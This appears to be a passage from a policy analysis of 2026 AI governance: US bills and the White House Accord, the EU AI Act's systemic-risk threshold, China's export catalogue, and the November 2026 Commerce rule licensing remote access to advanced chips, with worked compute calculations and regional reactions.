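Several bills would have made the review more public. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with independent audits and security tests, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, under which the Commerce Department would tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of leading models under civilian leadership. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said the job should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a large say, modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers.

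The administration chose a lighter approach. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (An executive order issued the same day directed officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as one page long. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

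The Accord covers how companies monitor their own models. It sets no capability floor and, according to the law firms, did not change the June review. On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Foreign governments as trusted partners

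The order does not specify whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was still unclear whether any would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

Some foreign access did exist. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with key cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers could not have done. But that access was for testing. Under the order, a government that wanted to use a model to repair the computer systems of its hospitals and power grid would depend on a decision by American officials and an American company, under criteria it could not read.

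### The European Union

The European Union publishes its floor. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its abilities or number of users. De Mooy's five questions show how far this differs from the American review:

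| Question | American review, as known | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A classified hacking test, for closed "state-of-the-art" models | More than 10^25 operations, or designation |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with no rule on what follows | No approval needed before release |
| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen by the developer and officials | The developer decides |
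| Can the developer appeal? | The order creates no right to | Yes, to the Commission and the EU courts |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing required | The Commission must publish a list of designated models |

Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model for testing, and can ask a company to restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

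The European threshold of 10^25 operations covers far more models than the American framework, which covers a handful of closed ones. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 77 models, including open-weight ones, would exceed the threshold by the end of 2026. But it can still miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, is below the threshold, so the Commission would have to designate that model individually.

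The Commission can use its power over market access to keep a dangerous American model out of Europe, but it cannot obtain a model that Washington or the developer withholds.

### China

China allowed foreign access to its leading open-weight models in this period. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open model in July 2026, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also let anyone in the world download their models. The Trump administration, by contrast, had considered liability rules for American companies that host Chinese models, and export restrictions on the developers.

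Beijing has a legal tool it could use, its catalogue of restricted technology exports. Since 2020 the catalogue has included certain AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation and some voice and interaction technology, and companies need a licence to transfer these abroad. It lists techniques and sets no performance level for models. The AI entries date from the dispute over selling TikTok's American business, and they have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing their models' weights.

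Chinese developers have a commercial reason to publish their models, since free models attract foreign users who might otherwise pay an American company. That reason would weaken if a Chinese model took a clear lead, because its developer could then charge for access. The Chinese government would also have more to protect.

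## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department removed the Framework from the regulations, eighteen months after promising to withdraw it. The repeal was part of a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly targets the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about a million H100-equivalents.

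The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed this one. WilmerHale takes this as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thought the controversy had driven the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department again skipped advance public comment, citing the 2018 export control act. The department is taking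 comments until January 19, 2027.

### The licence for data centres

Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips or servers, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in that group, including China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. The data centre can be in Paris or Johor, for example, and American operators are not exempt. BIS decides applications case by case.

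Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under the rule, exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use.

The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a company in Frankfurt buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the change as a transfer even though the chips have not moved, so the company needs a licence. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid this requirement. American export rules usually exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this exemption is unavailable when someone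 in the supply chain knows of a restricted use.

BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as a unit. On a plain reading, a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and stay under the limit at every site. This gap is more useful for running models than for training them, because training one large model across all ten sites would probably make them count as linked, while running separate copies of a finished model would not.

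Law firms also describe the count differently. WilmerHale describes it as all the access that restricted companies receive at a site, while Katten refers to the computing power supplied to a single company. If WilmerHale is right, ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each from the same data centre would together trigger the licence requirement.

Holland & Knight notes that BIS reads "for" a restricted company broadly, to include use by a customer from elsewhere who trains models in the data centre for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A data centre might therefore need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Singaporean firm that uses them to run a chatbot service for Alibaba, even if the chatbot is an open-weight model that Alibaba could download. The Framework had not restricted this kind of hosted access.

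**Recommender systems.** The licence requirement exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to rank products and posts, because BIS considers them less of a threat. A system that generates any new content does not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. The same H100 can rank videos or train a language model, so the exemption works only if the operator can tell what its customer is doing. Katten also found that the rule, which exempts these systems, contradicts a passage in its introduction under which operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

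Data centres already supplying restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a licence. This may be because an operator that keeps the same customer has not transferred anything. The practical threat is that BIS could stop the operator from getting more chips.

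### What 12 million TPP can do

The H100 is rated at 15,824, so it takes 759 of them to exceed the limit of 12 million. Newspapers gave figures from about 330 to 750 chips because they were counting different chip models.

| Chip | TPP | Number that fits under 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | About 200 |

At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Over a year, that is about 2.4 × 10^25 operations at full speed, or 8 × 10^24 at a third of full speed, which is more realistic for a large training run.

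| Training run | Operations | At full speed | At a third of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3 months | 9 months |
| The EU's threshold | 10^25 | 5 months | 15 months |
| The Framework's threshold for weights | 10^26 | 4.2 years | 12.7 years |

A Chinese company could therefore stay within the limit and, in less than a year, train a model like Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5. It would also need computing power for experiments and failed attempts, which can use more of it than the final run. Training a model at the 2026 frontier would take far too long. Developers with a deadline use bigger clusters, and even the one DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024 was 2.7 times the limit.

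The limit leaves more room for running models. If the weights of a leading open model take up one terabyte, 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold one copy, with some space left for users' conversations. A cluster of 758 could run 47 copies. If each copy handled 100 conversations at once, a number that varies a great deal between models, the cluster would serve about 4,700 people at a time, which is plenty for a large company but too few for a national chatbot.

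The limit is a fixed amount of computing power, so its effect will change as technology improves. Chips keep getting faster, so a rental that needs 200 chips to reach the limit today may need only 50 in a few years, when that might be an ordinary order for a medium-sized company. Better training methods will weaken the limit. If they improve threefold a year, the computing power allowed today will do nine times as much in two years.

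WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because the Framework let buyers import more than twice as much each year without a licence. However, that exemption was for buyers outside the embargoed countries. The new threshold applies to restricted companies, which cannot buy even one H100 without a licence, so renting is still easier for them than buying.

### Five countries and the Emirates

Apart from the data-centre rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*) that the four Southeast Asian countries had been hubs for smuggled or rented chips. According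 to the White House, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. Fedasiuk found Brazil harder to explain, but mentioned its loose rules on disclosing who owns a business.

No licence is necessary if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. This exclusion does not extend to the data-centre rule, so one shipment can pass the first test and fail the second:

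| Recipient | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Polish cloud company renting 700 H100s to a Chinese carmaker | No | No |
| The same company renting the carmaker 800 | No | Yes |
| Malaysian university with no Chinese customers | Yes | No |
| American cloud company in Malaysia, serving local firms | No, but monthly reports | No |
| The same company renting 800 H100s to ByteDance for a chatbot | No, but monthly reports | Yes |

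The rule ranks transactions by the volume of computing, the customer's ownership and the destination. Chip speed matters only for deciding which chips count.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions or a lower status in the export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. Other governments have to guess how much evasion the US will accept.

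The November rule keeps the existing system for the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a group of close partners but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Emirati government agencies are exempt, as are eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42. The Emirati companies' approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). An American cloud company outside the eight can therefore bring chips into Malaysia by filing reports but needs a licence to bring them into Abu Dhabi, while G42 can import them without one for now.

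### Chip factories

A Chinese company might also design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it, as Huawei did with TSMC. Under an earlier rule, factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer, or the factory can show that it isn't one. The November rule removes some of the ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

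This also affects friendly countries such as Israel. Holland & Knight points out that a designer can be "authorized" only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of close American partners, neither of which includes Israel. Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already given them "approved" status.

### What the rule drops

The rule returns most countries to the position they were in before January 2025. BIS repealed the worldwide licence requirement, the three groups of countries, the national caps and the approved-company programme with its security conditions. A Polish or Swiss company can again import as many chips as it likes if it has no restricted customers. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept its worldwide control over foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

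BIS also deleted 4E091, the licence requirement for model weights, and the provision that extended it to weights produced abroad. A developer no longer needs a licence merely because it trained a closed model with more than 10^26 operations.

BIS could still use broader powers to control closed weights. The weights probably still count as technology or software under the export regulations, so the catch-all rules on weapons programmes and military-intelligence users could apply. The government can blacklist a recipient, after which suppliers need a licence to send it most American items. It can write to a single developer, as Lutnick did to Anthropic in June, and it could create a new category under the 2018 act's provisions on emerging technologies. But developers no longer have a published threshold they can use to determine in advance when their weights need a licence.

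### Can BIS license a service?

BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Fedasiuk says the department considered controlling such services in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers decided it lacked the authority.

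The House passed a bill to supply that authority, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would add remote access to the exports, re-exports and transfers that BIS can regulate under the 2018 act, and let BIS issue licences and impose penalties. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate version, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

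WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, which now weakens the department's position. BIS answers that the rule regulates hardware and is "a logical extension of existing controls". Export rules have long depended on what a recipient will do with an item, so a licence requirement for new chips that the seller knows will serve a Chinese company looks fairly secure. The argument is weaker for chips already abroad, where the only new event is that the operator has signed up a customer, and weakest for operators who are still serving the customers they had before the rule.

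Because the rule depends on an export or a foreign transfer, it also appears to leave out chips that never left the United States. A Chinese company renting a cluster in Virginia would seem to need no licence under it. The bill covers access itself, so it could reach that case too.

BIS also now says that its October 2023 licence requirement for chips sent abroad "for" a company headquartered in China always covered data centres where such a company was the indirect purchaser or used more than half of the computing power. It says violators should report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban. The history supports that criticism, since BIS asked for comments on rented computing power in the same October 2023 rule and left it uncontrolled. BIS's reading is more plausible for a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant, which differs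 little from the tenant buying the chips itself.

Nvidia seems to have taken that line seriously. It had told customers it would not sell to anyone who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

### Southeast Asia and Beijing

The governments most affected promised to cooperate. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres should comply, and his ministry asked Washington to clarify the licensing rules. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but offered to help American officials with checks, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He expected the loss of trade to be manageable because most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the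 country. He was more worried about the chips that Singaporean companies use themselves.

Malaysia has more at stake, since data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports an estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the curbs would take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027 in the worst case, which was a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. That is a small loss for the whole economy, but it would fall heavily on the state of Johor, where most of the new data centres are.

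The rule also favours American cloud companies. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI firms in Singapore, expected new projects with Chinese links to face "delays of months". He thought telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips would suffer, while those that rent from an American provider would be less affected. The rule gives governments in the region that wanted to own their AI infrastructure a reason to rent it from Microsoft or Amazon instead.

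China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17 without naming any, and its Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Two days later, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen as the rule, the strictest yet on renting Nvidia's Blackwell chips, took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's official summary of the meeting did not mention chips. Trump said in an interview that week that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced.

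China could put pressure on the data centres directly. In May 2025 its Commerce Ministry warned that companies that followed American restrictions on Huawei's chips might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. Okun and Viterale note in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that if Beijing took the same approach again, a company doing business with both countries could not obey the rules of both.

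On November 24 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, and Malaysia told its data centres not to host them. Malaysia's order was easy to carry out because it named the companies. The remote-access rule requires operators to find the Chinese customers themselves, and Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of those customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose their customers, and most had promised them confidentiality. Some only rent out buildings and power to companies that bring their own chips, so they may not know who is using the machines.
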